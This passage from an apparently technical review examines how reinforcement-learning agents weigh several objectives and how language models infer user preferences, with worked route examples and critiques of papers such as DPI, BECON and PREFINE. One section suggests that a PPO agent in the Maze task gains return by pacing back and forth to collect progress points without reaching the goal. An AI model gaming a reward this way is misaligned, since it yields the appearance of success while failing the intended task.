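Such a schedule is easy to inspect. A safety officer can read that ice means 0.2, work out that the robot will take route C, and check every entry with a trial run. If the designer has foreseen the events and chosen sensible weights, inference adds little and may introduce errors.

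The schedule fails when something happens that isn't in the table. A flood raises no flag, so the robot keeps its weight at 0.5. Events can also coincide, and five events that can occur in any combination make 32 cases. If a designer averages the weights for ice and a tight deadline, she gets 0.5 and the robot takes B, even if she would want ice to override the deadline.

A rule can also set the weights directly from the state, without a flag. Liu and colleagues wrote two such rules to compare with their learned weights in the fruit-and-battery game. The agent starts with six points of energy, loses one with every action, and can end the game at any time by asking for help. The energy rule puts 0.9 of the weight on energy when three points or fewer remain, and 0.9 on achievement otherwise. With this rule, the agent survived 11.8 steps on average, compared with 12.9 when both weights stayed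 at 0.5. The battery rule puts all the weight on energy while any battery remains and all of it on achievement afterwards, and the agent survived 14.5 steps with it.

The scoring probably explains the difference. Once the batteries are gone, every further step only loses energy points, so an agent that cares mainly about energy does best to ask for help immediately. The energy rule makes the agent care about energy at that moment. It also makes the agent neglect batteries early on, and it collected 1.6 per game instead of 2.1. A designer who knows the game well can write the better rule in one line, but low energy is the more obvious trigger.

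### A weight that rises while a limit is broken

Sometimes a designer knows which outcomes are acceptable but not which weights produce them. Suppose the robot's safety score has to average at least 5 per trip. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns this limit into a weight. The robot takes the route with the highest value of speed + λ × safety, and after each trip it updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(5 − safety)),

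where η is the step size. The multiplier rises after a trip that falls short and falls after one that does better than required. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives safety a weight of λ/(1 + λ). The table follows three trips with η = 0.08.

| Trip | λ before | Weight on safety | Route | Safety score | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | A | 0 | 0.80 |
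| 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 | B | 6 | 0.72 |

B is the best route while λ is between 0.5 and 1.75. Each trip by B lowers λ by 0.08, so λ eventually drops below 0.5. The robot then takes A once, and λ jumps up again. The robot settles into five trips by B for every trip by A, which gives an average safety score of exactly 5.

This rule needs no list of events. If ice cuts B's safety score to 4, the multiplier rises until the robot makes some trips by C. But the rule responds only after a shortfall. It also controls the average rather than each trip, so a designer who can't accept one dangerous trip in six has to state a different limit.

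The multiplier can also keep growing when no available route meets the limit. Suppose roadworks close B and C for 50 trips, starting when λ is 0.8. The robot can only take A, so λ reaches 20.8. After the roads reopen, the robot takes C 48 times in a row before λ falls low enough for it to choose B. Control engineers call this windup, and a cap on λ limits it.

### Weights supplied from outside

A preference-conditioned policy can also take new weights from a user or another program while it runs. In 2019 Abels and colleagues trained a single network to estimate returns across the whole range of weights. Yang and colleagues tested that method on a version of their six-nutrient navigation task with 64 possible destinations. When they supplied the weights, the method's weighted return was on average within 1.6 per cent of the best possible, compared with 0.6 per cent for their own envelope method.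 They also trained a restaurant-booking system to balance the success of a conversation against its length, and the system succeeded more often when users gave success more weight.

A policy that treats its current weights as permanent can plan badly if those weights are about to change. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* (Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa, 2023) treats the weights as part of the state, so the agent explores situations and preferences together. Fixed weights are then a special case in which that part of the state never changes.

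For example, suppose the weight on speed is 0.8 when the robot sets off, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.2 before the trip earns any points. At 0.8, A is worth 8.0 and B is worth 6.8. At 0.2, A is worth 2.0 and B is worth 6.2. The expected values are 6.2 for A and 6.6 for B, so a robot that allows for the possible change takes B, while one that ignores it takes A.

To plan in this way, the robot must be trained on realistic weight changes, so the designer has to know roughly how the weights change. The method also needs someone to supply the weights and a policy whose behavior matches them. The behavior of the conditioned policy trained on Snake did not always match its weights.

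### Searching for the weights behind a score

A score can replace the weights if it already depends on the hidden preference. In the earlier example, the dispatcher knew route B's return vector as well as its total of 6.8, and could therefore infer that w = 0.8. Yang and colleagues' search needs only the score.

They first train a preference-conditioned policy and freeze it. On the new task, they draw weight vectors from a truncated Gaussian distribution, with means μ that sum to one and a fixed spread. The policy plays an episode with each draw, and the search looks for the means that maximize

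E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], averaged over the weights drawn around μ,

where rₜ is the scalar reward at step t. It combines random search with a policy gradient, which moves μ towards draws that scored well.

Suppose the hidden weight on speed is 0.8 and the search starts at μ = 0.5. It draws 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75, which make the robot take C, B and A. The trips score 2.0, 6.8 and 8.0, for an average of 5.6. The draw of 0.75 scores above the average and the draw of 0.3 scores well below it, so both push μ upwards.

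When μ is well above 2/3, nearly every draw leads to A and scores 8.0, so the search is as likely to return 0.95 as 0.8. The weights it finds produce the right behaviour but can be some distance from the hidden ones. If the return vectors are visible and the score is exact, solving linear equations is more accurate. With five objectives, four suitably varied episodes are enough, because the weights sum to one.

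The search was less reliable in Super Mario than in the nutrient task. It put 0.70 of the weight on coins when the hidden preference was only for coins, but when the preference was only for defeating enemies, it put 0.39 on coins and 0.23 on enemies. Yang and colleagues also ran the search on the game's ordinary score, where it gave 0.37 to moving forward and 0.23 to time. They consider this consistent with how people play, though there are no true weights to check it against.

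In all the tests with a known answer, the hidden preference put all its weight on a single objective, so the tests don't show how well the search recovers a mixed preference, such as the courier's. The search also needs the hidden weights to stay the same throughout, so it would fail if the preference changed within an episode.

### BECON: correcting a signal that may be wrong

Suppose a customer sets the robot's weight on speed in an app and later changes their mind without updating the setting. The robot's signal is then out of date. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) presents an agent designed for situations like this. The agent receives a signalled weight vector and a signalled limit on the cost of each step, and it treats both as possibly wrong.

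A GRU, the kind of recurrent network that DPI also uses, reads a short history of states, actions, reward vectors, costs and earlier signals. It produces a Gaussian belief over 64 hidden numbers, from which two further networks compute an inferred weight vector and an inferred limit. For each objective, BECON then calculates

weight used = (1 − α) × signalled weight + α × inferred weight, with α = α_max exp(−u),

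and adjusts the results to form valid weights. Here u is the estimated uncertainty for that objective, and α_max caps the influence of the inferred weights. Suppose the signal puts 0.8 on speed, BECON infers 0.5, and α_max is 0.5. With u = 0.2 for both objectives, the robot uses 0.68. With u = 2, it stays close to the signal and uses 0.78.

The right mixture also depends on how accurate the signal is. Bui and Huynh prove that if the two errors are independent and average zero, the best share for the inferred value is the variance of the signal's error divided by the sum of both variances. If the signal has a standard error of 0.15 and the inference 0.10, that share is 69 per cent. If the signal's standard error doubles, the share rises to 90 per cent. BECON's formula has no separate term for the signal's reliability, so the designer has to account for it through α_max or rely on the network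 to learn it.

A longer history averages out more noise but includes more outdated information. Under Bui and Huynh's assumptions, the best length grows as (1/ρ)^(2/3), where ρ is the rate of drift, so if preferences drift eight times more slowly, the best history is four times as long. In tests on three tasks with simulated robots, a history of four steps gave the highest reward under the true, changing weights. On one of the tasks, eight steps did worse than no history at all.

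The main drift tests changed the hidden weights and cost limit every 50 steps, added noise to the signalled weights, and delayed the signalled limit by 20 steps. BECON earned the highest weighted reward on all eight tasks, beating the best alternative by 1 to 32 per cent. But much of its advantage may come from being a better learner overall, because it also led on every task when the weights and limits were fixed.

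Varying α_max isolates the effect of correcting the signal. The table gives the average weighted reward per step under drift.

| α_max | HalfCheetah, two objectives | Ant, four objectives | HalfCheetah, five objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (signal only) | 4.41 | 8.46 | 5.31 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 | 8.47 | 6.94 |
| 0.5 | 4.49 | 8.45 | 5.67 |
| 0.75 | 4.26 | 8.50 | 4.81 |
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.42 | 1.66 |

Correcting the signal improved performance by at most 2 per cent on the first two tasks and by 31 per cent on the third, but these tests have no error bars. If the uncertainty estimates were reliable, raising α_max to 1 should do little harm, because BECON would still rely on the signal whenever its inference was poor. The collapse in the last column suggests that the inferred weights were sometimes wrong even when their estimated uncertainty was low.

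The likely reason is that the reward vector and the cost in Bui and Huynh's model depend only on the state and the agent's action, so they can't reveal the true weights. The history's only evidence about the weights is the earlier signals. Averaging these can reduce noise, but it can't reveal a new cost limit before the delayed signal arrives. The training objectives don't compare the inferred weights with the true ones either. A customer's score for each trip would provide the missing evidence.

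BECON enforces the cost limit with a Lagrange multiplier that a network computes from the belief and the estimated limit. This did hardly better than a single ordinary multiplier. On the two tasks where Bui and Huynh compared them, the weighted rewards were 4.08 and 4.53 with the network and 4.06 and 4.50 with the single multiplier, and neither version broke the limit.

However, the limit was seldom hard to meet. The cost of a step is one hundredth of the average squared action, so for actions between −1 and 1 it cannot exceed 0.01, the limit in the main tests with fixed weights. The limit was harder to meet on Hopper, a one-legged robot with a larger range of actions, where BECON found an acceptable solution but two of the four competing methods did not. BECON also stayed within a stricter fixed limit of 0.005 on two other tasks where a competing method often or always failed. But the drift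 tests left out Hopper, and the competing methods rarely broke the limit in them, so these tests provide little evidence of how well BECON follows a changing limit.

### Weights learned from survival

Liu and colleagues use survival as the reward to train a map from each state to the weights for a frozen controller, without needing a signal or a rule. A critic network estimates the future survival reward for each combination of state and weights, and training shifts the map's output in the direction that raises this estimate.

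This is hard because the controller always takes the action it rates highest. Most small changes to the weights therefore have no effect, just as the courier takes B at any weight between 0.36 and 0.67, but at certain points a tiny change switches the action. The critic has to learn to approximate these jumps smoothly enough to guide the map.

In the basic game, the map kept the agent alive for 15.0 steps on average, half a step longer than the battery rule. The averages cover 200,000 games, so chance in the games can't explain the gap, though another training run might change it. Through training, the map came to follow much the same rule. In 93 per cent of the states where it put almost all the weight on achievement, no batteries were left.

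The best possible average is 16 steps. An agent survives for 6 + 5n steps if it uses each of n batteries only when it has one point of energy left, and a game has two batteries on average. A network that Liu and colleagues trained to choose actions directly for survival reached 16.0. The learned map closed about two thirds of the gap between the best fixed weights and the 16-step maximum, and the battery rule closed about half.

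The map falls short partly because it can only choose among behaviours that the controller already has. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss disappears if these behaviours include the best action in every state. Otherwise, they bound the loss by

γ/(1 − γ) × ε × the best achievable value,

where ε measures how far the available behaviours are from the best ones in the worst state. The bound is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, an ε of just 0.01 allows a loss of 99 per cent. It therefore explains why a gap can exist but doesn't predict its size.

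The agent with the learned map also collected 1.4 pieces of fruit per game, while the agent trained directly for survival collected 0.1. Liu and colleagues present this as a richer organization of behaviour. But the map earned no points for fruit, so the agent probably collected it because the controller's behaviours had been trained to value fruit.

In the larger game with danger zones, the map had a smaller advantage. The agent survived 14.8 steps with the map, 14.4 with a similar battery rule and 14.2 with all the weight fixed on energy. An agent trained directly for survival lasted 16.3 steps.

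Liu and colleagues also argue that explicit weights make the agent's priorities easy to interpret. In their larger game, though, someone reading the weights would sometimes wrongly think that the agent was looking for energy. The map sometimes put nearly all the weight on energy after the last battery had gone, when the agent could no longer gain any. When those weights are fixed from the start, the controller usually asks for help once the batteries run out, so it had little training in the low-energy states that come later. The map had learned to use these weights because the controller's actions in those states happened to keep the agent alive.

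## Inference compared with fixed weights, rules and an oracle

Cao and colleagues compared DPI with agents that kept fixed weights, followed hand-written schedules or received signals about events. They used three simulated tasks: Queue, Maze and a modified HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged figure runs forwards. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments independently.

### The tasks and their events

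In Queue, the agent observes its place in line, the length of the queue, the speed of service, its energy, the time left and whether it has just cut in. It earns a point for advancing, loses one for each step of waiting, and loses energy and fairness points for cutting in. It earns a bonus if it gets its food before the deadline. During an episode, a crowd may arrive, service may slow down, or the agent may suddenly lose energy.

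In Maze, the agent has up to 200 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. Besides hazard surges and energy droughts, it can face deadline shocks, which remove 30 per cent of the remaining time. One episode may contain several of these events.

HalfCheetah's three objectives are speed, effort and energy. The runner starts with 200 steps and 100 units of energy. A deadline shock halves the remaining time, a speed surge multiplies the reward for speed by 1.5, and an energy drought doubles the energy that every action uses.

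Cao and colleagues trained each agent with ten random seeds and ran 200 test episodes per seed. They report the mean return per episode and the success rate, which in the first two tasks is the share of episodes in which the agent gets its food or reaches the goal. They also measure recovery from an event at time t* by averaging the reward over the next K steps:

PS@K = (rₜ*₊₁ + … + rₜ*₊ₖ) / K, for K from 1 to 8.

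The agents differ in where their weights come from and in what else they receive.

| Agent | Source of its weights | Privileged information |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None, since it picks actions at random | None |
| Fixed | One vector that favours progress and the deadline | None |
| Random switching | New random weights during the episode | None |
| Heuristic | Hand-written schedule, converted into static settings | Types of event |
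| Envelope | Hand-written weights for each event, fed to a Q-learning policy | Event signals |
| Dense Oracle | Hand-written rule that updates the weights at every step | Event signals, time and energy |
| PPO on return | None, since it trains on the scalar reward used for scoring | The evaluation weights |
| PPO on success | None, since it trains on one point for each success | The success signal, in training |
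| DPI | Inferred from recent states | None |

### Results in Queue and Maze

| Agent | Queue return | Queue success | Maze return | Maze success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −24.2 ± 0.6 | 17.3% ± 10.4 | −223.6 ± 10.6 | 0% |
| Fixed | −4.2 ± 2.6 | 10.1% ± 3.2 | 16.2 ± 1.6 | 1.1% |
| Random switching | −4.3 ± 0.01 | 11.4% ± 4.0 | −23.7 ± 4.4 | 0.01% |
| Heuristic | −1.6 ± 0.01 | 10.1% ± 8.1 | −3.7 ± 0.2 | 0% |
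| Envelope | −3.5 ± 0.02 | 25.1% ± 6.0 | 10.4 ± 0.2 | 0.01% |
| PPO on return | 15.0 ± 0.5 | 1.0% ± 0.1 | 85.6 ± 0.1 | 0.05% |
| PPO on success | −5.6 ± 5.2 | 46.9% ± 0.0 | −15.3 ± 1.0 | 61.1% ± 0.1 |
| Dense Oracle | 14.4 ± 5.2 | 49.3% ± 15.4 | 40.3 ± 3.7 | 62.9% ± 0.02 |
| DPI | 10.3 ± 0.02 | 40.0% ± 2.8 | 30.2 ± 1.2 | 59.0% ± 0.1 |

DPI clearly beat the first five agents, which make up the paper's main comparison. It also recovered fastest after events in Queue, where Heuristic and Envelope stayed low and Fixed did moderately well.

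These baselines were weak. In Queue, an agent acting at random gets its food 17.3 per cent of the time, and Fixed, Random switching and Heuristic all averaged less. Envelope did better, but its margin overlaps with the random agent's. Envelope also uses Q-learning, while the main version of DPI uses PPO. The Q-learning version of DPI was 4 points ahead of Envelope in Queue, well within the margins, though it kept a large lead in Maze.

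The margins are hard to trust. The paper defines them as 1.96σ/√N with N = 200 episodes. For a success rate, this formula gives at most 6.9 points, but the oracle's margin in Queue is 15.4. At DPI's success rate in Maze, it should give 6.8 points, but the paper reports 0.1. Even if all 2,000 test episodes counted as independent, the margin in Maze would still be about 2 points for each success rate and 3 for the difference between two agents.

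### Hand-written rules that failed and one that worked

Cao and colleagues take Heuristic's failure in Maze as a sign that simple hand-written schedules cannot cope with so many combinations of events. But the Dense Oracle, which had the highest success rate in both tasks, also gets its weights from a hand-written rule. Besides raising the weight on hazards as they intensify, that rule gradually raises the weight on the deadline as time runs out.

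The oracle succeeded in 62.9 per cent of mazes and Envelope in 0.01 per cent, although both received the event signals. The state in Maze already includes the oracle's additional inputs, time and energy, so the difference must come mostly from how each agent used its information. The oracle's rule may be better, or PPO may have learned the task where Q-learning failed. Two particular schedules failed in this comparison, but that gives no reason to think that a designer who knows the task can't write a good one.

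### Fixed objectives and flexible behaviour

Ordinary PPO trained only on success did better than DPI by that measure, with 46.9 per cent in Queue and 61.1 per cent in Maze. Its 2.1-point lead in Maze could easily be chance, but its 7-point lead in Queue is less likely to be. This agent had no event signals at test time and inferred no weights. It could still respond to events because its policy chooses actions based on the state, which in these tasks shows when the queue is longer or the battery is emptier.

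Its reward also closely resembles the deadline objective, one of the five, which gives a reward only when the agent finishes in time. A fixed vector with all its weight on the deadline would therefore provide nearly the same training signal. Cao and colleagues conclude from the Fixed agent's failures that "no single fixed preference vector is sufficient" for all the events. The deadline-only vector might well be sufficient for success alone, but they did not report testing it.

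As further evidence, they trained policies in Queue under a grid of fixed weight vectors, once in normal conditions and once with all three events in force. When they plotted progress against the deadline penalty, the best outcomes lay in a different region after the events than before. They infer that no single vector suits both conditions. But they trained separate policies for the two conditions, and if training succeeds, any vector of positive weights produces an undominated policy in each. The shift shows that the events changed which outcomes were possible. Likewise, the courier with w = 0.7 takes A in dry weather and B in the rain without any change of preference.

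PPO on success succeeded often but had poor returns, while PPO on return had the highest returns of any agent but almost no successes. Maze's scoring may explain the high returns. An agent that never arrives never earns the deadline bonus, so its positive return must come from progress, the only other objective with positive rewards. The paper says that each step towards the goal earns a point and a step away loses none. An agent that moves back and forth for 200 steps can therefore collect 100 progress points, while one that goes straight to the goal soon stops earning them.

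DPI did reasonably well on both measures, and no agent without event signals beat it on both. It was at a disadvantage because each PPO agent trained directly on one of the two test scores, while DPI trained on neither. A PPO agent trained on the sum of the two scores would be a useful addition, since it might achieve the same balance without any preference weights.

### Changing priorities and a constant score

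The return score uses the same evaluation weights throughout an episode. This is odd for a study of changing priorities, because an agent that changes its trade-off scores higher only if the new trade-off is also better under those weights.

Suppose the evaluation weight on speed is 0.5 and the customer now needs the parcel urgently. A delivery robot that correctly moves to w = 0.8 takes A and scores 5.0, while one that misses the change takes B and scores 6.5. The measure of recovery after an event has the same problem because it uses the same scalar reward.

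Neither these scores nor the cosine similarity can show that DPI infers the right weights, because it has no true weights to recover and its training already pushes the weights towards the returns. A more direct test would hide a preference in the task, change it partway through, and score the agent by the new weights, as Bui and Huynh did with BECON. The change would also have to be detectable from the state, which is the only input to DPI's appraisal network.

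### The cost of missing signals

The gap between DPI and the Dense Oracle is the paper's best estimate of what an agent loses by not having privileged signals.

| Task | Return, DPI and oracle | Success, DPI and oracle | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 10.3 and 14.4 | 40.0% and 49.3% | 9.3 points |
| Maze | 30.2 and 40.3 | 59.0% and 62.9% | 3.9 points |
| HalfCheetah | 42.1 and 67.0 | 81.0% and 99.98% | 19.0 points |

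The oracle averages higher than DPI on both measures in every task, but Cao and colleagues write that DPI "matches or surpasses" strong fixed-weight and oracle baselines in HalfCheetah. They also call DPI's success rate and recovery superior in a comparison that includes the oracle, although the table for that comparison shows a lower success rate for DPI than for the oracle and has no recovery figures.

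The oracle's lead is uncertain in Queue, where its interval runs from about 34 to 65 per cent and includes DPI's result. In Maze, the gap in success rate is only slightly larger than chance would explain. In HalfCheetah, the intervals are far apart. There, DPI did beat a PPO version of Envelope, which had a return of 13.5 and a success rate of 53.3 per cent.

The HalfCheetah result is the hardest to interpret. The agent observes only the runner's posture and movement, not the remaining time or energy. According to the paper's description, events change the time limit, the rewards and the energy cost, but not how the body moves. The observations therefore contain no evidence that an event has happened, so DPI's weights cannot respond to one. Its 81 per cent success rate must come from behaviour that works fairly well whether or not an event occurs. It is also unclear what counts as success,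 because the paper describes a bonus for reaching a goal state but lists no such state among the ways an episode can end.

Queue has the reverse problem, since the state already contains the queue's length, the speed of service and the agent's energy. Event signals add little to this, so the oracle's lead in Queue probably comes more from the quality of its rule than from its information. A cleaner experiment would add the event signals to the appraisal network's input and leave DPI's training unchanged, so that any improvement would be due to the signals.

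### When the state gives the answer away

Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, developed a way to measure this kind of redundancy. They study hidden physical conditions, such as a wind that blows throughout an episode. Their measure, predictive headroom, is the information that the hidden condition θ adds about the next state s′ when the current state s and action a are already known:

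I(θ; s′ | s, a).

In one test, an agent moves at random around a small grid while a hidden wind pushes it. If every position and every wind are equally likely, knowing the wind adds 0.871 nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. At the positions the agent actually visits, the figure falls to 0.620, partly because walls block the wind's effect. It drops to 0.077 once the calculation includes what each position reveals about the wind. An agent in the eastern corner has probably been blown there, so its position is evidence of the wind's direction. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps removed most of this evidence and raised the figure to 0.723.

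A second test gave similarly low headroom for a different reason. The hidden condition was the chance that an action would fail, and knowing it added only 0.062 nats even when every position was equally likely. Smirnov and colleagues measured predictions under random actions, not returns under a trained policy, so their figures do not translate directly into performance. But they show why an agent can come close to an oracle without inferring much. The oracle has little advantage if the state reveals the hidden condition or the condition hardly matters.

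### Inferred and supplied conditions in other studies

Research on hidden physical conditions provides better-controlled comparisons than the DPI paper. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots under varying conditions, such as mass, limb length and gravity. In some tasks, a hidden switch reversed the effect of every motor command or swapped two of the controls. The agents that inferred the condition used an encoder that read recent movements and learned by predicting the next one. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

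| How the agent handles the condition | All tasks | One behaviour suits all conditions | Conditions need different behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Receives it as an extra input | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Infers it and uses it as an extra input | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Receives it and uses it to adjust the policy's parameters | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Infers it and uses it to adjust shared parameters | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

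The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, because the policy uses the condition in the same way in both. The agent did 0.01 worse when it had to infer the condition, which is well within the margins of error. The last method did better than both agents that received the true condition, but it has a different design, so its lead doesn't mean that an inferred condition is better than the true one.

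The middle column also shows that a benchmark can easily fail to measure the value of inference. When one behaviour suits every condition, an agent that ignores the condition scores 0.71, the same as one that receives it as an extra input. The scores differ only when the conditions require incompatible actions. In DPI's tasks, one policy that takes the state as input can handle many of the events, as the results for PPO on success show.

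An agent given the true condition does not always perform best. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows the usual practice of treating such an agent as the upper bound and an agent with no information as the lower bound. But Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) found several exceptions to this upper bound in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*.

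Röder and colleagues trained agents to swing a ball into a cup under gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 m/s² (Earth's is 9.8) and with strings of varying length, then tested them on values outside the training range. Agents that received the true values scored 0.227 and 0.278, while one that inferred the conditions from its own movements scored 0.372. The researchers suggest that the agents with the true values had overfitted to the values used in training. When a simulated walker had to work from camera images, however, the best agent with true values scored slightly higher than the best agent without them, at 0.777 against 0.758.

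The Dense Oracle is not an upper bound in DPI's tasks either, since PPO on return had higher returns in both Queue and Maze. An oracle's performance depends on how it uses its information, so a different hand-written rule would have produced a different gap.

### Inferring weights from rewards

Hidden gravity is easier to infer than hidden preferences partly because an encoder that gets gravity wrong will mispredict where the ball goes, and training can correct it. DPI's weights don't provide a prediction that can be checked in this way. An agent's inferred weights can be checked similarly if it sees scalar rewards that depend on the hidden weights, but it then uses more than interaction alone.

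*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind called OpTI-BFM. It starts from a large family of policies trained without rewards, along with predictions of how much of each feature a policy will collect. The features serve as objectives. Rupf and colleagues assume that the reward on a new task is a weighted sum of the features, and the agent estimates the weights by linear regression on the rewards it receives as it acts.

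The estimate comes with a set of weights that remain plausible. At each step the agent follows the policy with the highest return under any of them. Suppose the delivery robot's early, noisy scores leave w between 0.4 and 0.7. Route A's return could be as high as 7.0, B's 6.7 and C's 6.0, so the robot tries A. If A scores about 5.5, w is near 0.55, and the robot switches to B. DPI also picks the candidate with the highest predicted return, but it gets no score that could show its weights were wrong.

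Rupf and colleagues compare an agent that updates its choice once per episode with an agent that knows the weights. They prove that the first agent's total shortfall over n episodes grows roughly as d√n, where d is the number of features. The average shortfall per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The proof assumes perfectly trained policies and a reward that is linear in the features, apart from random noise. In tests on simulated robots, where these assumptions did not hold exactly, the method identified new tasks within a few episodes. It eventually matched or exceeded the standard approach, which estimates the weights from a much larger set of states labelled with rewards.

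## Inferring weights from what users and language models do

An assistant that books flights or orders lunch rarely receives a score for each decision, so it has to infer what its user cares about from choices, conversations and complaints. Many of these assistants now run on large language models, which take in this evidence as text. Language models also make choices, so an observer can try to infer their trade-offs too.

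### Flights with hidden weights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can infer weights from choices alone. The simulated user weighs four features of a flight: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so unlike preference weights, these can be negative and need not sum to one. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all zero. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one and learns which the user chose. After each round, it also makes recommendations for 100 new sets of flights, without feedback.

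The simulated user never makes a mistake, so an exact benchmark is possible. The "Bayesian Assistant" starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely, then discards every one who would have chosen differently from the simulated user. It recommends the best flight under the average weights of those that remain. The dispatcher used the same reasoning for a courier who always takes the best route. The table shows how often each assistant picked the user's favourite among the new flights. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

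| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People acting as the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Asking the models to reason step by step, giving them the features as plain numbers, and extending the task to 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. But all of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none were trained to reason at length, so the table is weak evidence about the systems in use now.

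Qiu and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, to imitate transcripts of either an oracle that knew the weights or the Bayesian Assistant. In the final round, the models reached 61, 62 and 53 per cent after training on the oracle, and 76, 75 and 68 per cent after training on the Bayesian Assistant. Training on the Bayesian Assistant worked better even though it often guesses wrong in the early rounds and the oracle never does. A likely reason is that the oracle's early answers depend on weights the model can't see, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guesses follow from the choices in the transcript.

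The three models trained on the Bayesian Assistant also improved on tasks they had not trained on. They scored 59 to 66 per cent for hotels, compared with 36 to 41 per cent before training, and 69 to 73 per cent for real products in a simulated shop, compared with 43 to 59 per cent before training.

This training does not require the models to state numerical weights. But when the simulated user asked them to rate its preferences from 1 to 5, recommendations calculated from those ratings were generally better than the models' own, so the models could often state the weights better than they could use them to make recommendations.

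Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose a flight from each of five sets. Every assistant predicted these choices less accurately than those of simulated users, because people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences. The trained models did better than the Bayesian Assistant. This is not very surprising, because the Bayesian Assistant gives zero probability to any choice that doesn't match a person's weights, so one careless choice permanently rules out the true weights. A Boltzmann model would have been a fairer reference because it allows for occasional mistakes.

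The untrained models predicted real people's choices fairly well from the start but then failed to improve. Many people want similar things from a flight, so a good prior can predict many of their choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the untrained models as tending to assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption fails for users who would pay more to avoid a night in an airport.

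Language models also depart from Bayesian reasoning in that their predictions depend on the order of their examples, as *Everything Is Prediction* points out. Shuffling the five choices should not change the predictions unless the user's weights might have changed along the way.

### From tool calls to a verbal rule

Flights are a convenient test because every option has the same four features, but an assistant's records are more varied. A user might book a cheap restaurant, visit a free museum and rent a compact car, then ask for a flight without mentioning the class. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,695 such requests from 459 histories, each with about 15 conversations. The evidence includes the bookings and what users said, such as a request for a cheap restaurant, but users never state a general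 wish to save money.

The requests come in three kinds. In recall, the missing detail appears repeatedly in the history, so the assistant can copy it. In induction, it appears only once, and the assistant has to judge from other bookings whether it was typical. In transfer, it never appears. For example, the user has never chosen a flight class, and the assistant has to infer a preference for economy from their choices of museums and cars.

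The same paper introduces PREFINE, which keeps a written hypothesis about the user. After each conversation, one language model proposes a revised hypothesis and another checks it against the whole record, sending it back with comments up to five times. The table compares PREFINE with giving the model the full history. Scores are out of 100, for requests with no surrounding conversation.

| Model | Memory | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
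|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Full history | 52.7 | 48.1 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5 | PREFINE | 82.3 | 76.2 | 39.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Full history | 65.5 | 52.2 | 14.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | PREFINE | 79.8 | 75.6 | 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Full history | 44.0 | 30.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PREFINE | 71.7 | 59.9 | 24.7 |

Scores fall from recall to transfer in every row. Of four other memory systems, which store or retrieve pieces of the history, only one improved transfer for any of these three models, by one point with GPT-5. Writing down a general preference helped much more, but most transfer requests remained unsolved. Transfer was easier when the request came with the opening turns of the conversation. In that setting, GPT-5 scored 42.9 with the full history and 68.0 with PREFINE.

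A preference stated in words doesn't specify how much of one thing an agent would give up for another. "Values speed more than safety" is true of a courier with w = 0.6 and of one with w = 0.8, but the first takes route B and the second takes A. The benchmark avoids this problem by defining five preferences, such as low cost, and fixing in advance which bookings express each one. In a check with 19 people, 89.7 per cent of judgements about cost and 97.4 per cent about party size agreed with those definitions. But someone who eats cheaply and pays for a comfortable hotel may have steady weights on money and comfort, and the benchmark would still count a four-star hotel as evidence against a preference for low cost.

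### Counting what the user accepts

In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) move the statistics out of the language model. Suppose a user asks for a cappuccino and six ordering apps could supply it. The language model identifies the type of request, and a small program on the user's device picks the app that has worked best before. The language model then checks whether the user named a particular app and, if so, uses that one instead. The program learns from whether the user was satisfied with each choice, so its evidence is feedback and not just behaviour. It infers numbers that describe how often the user wants each app, but not why.

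The simplest version chooses the app with the highest rate of successes per attempt, but it can get stuck. Suppose the user wants app X on 60 per cent of days, Y on 30 and Z on 10. If the program first tries Y on a day when Y is right, Y has a positive rate while X, which it hasn't tried, has a rate of zero. The program will then keep choosing Y unless the user asks for another app by name. A second version adds a bonus for apps with little data, much as the optimistic agent in the previous section tried routes that might turn out well.

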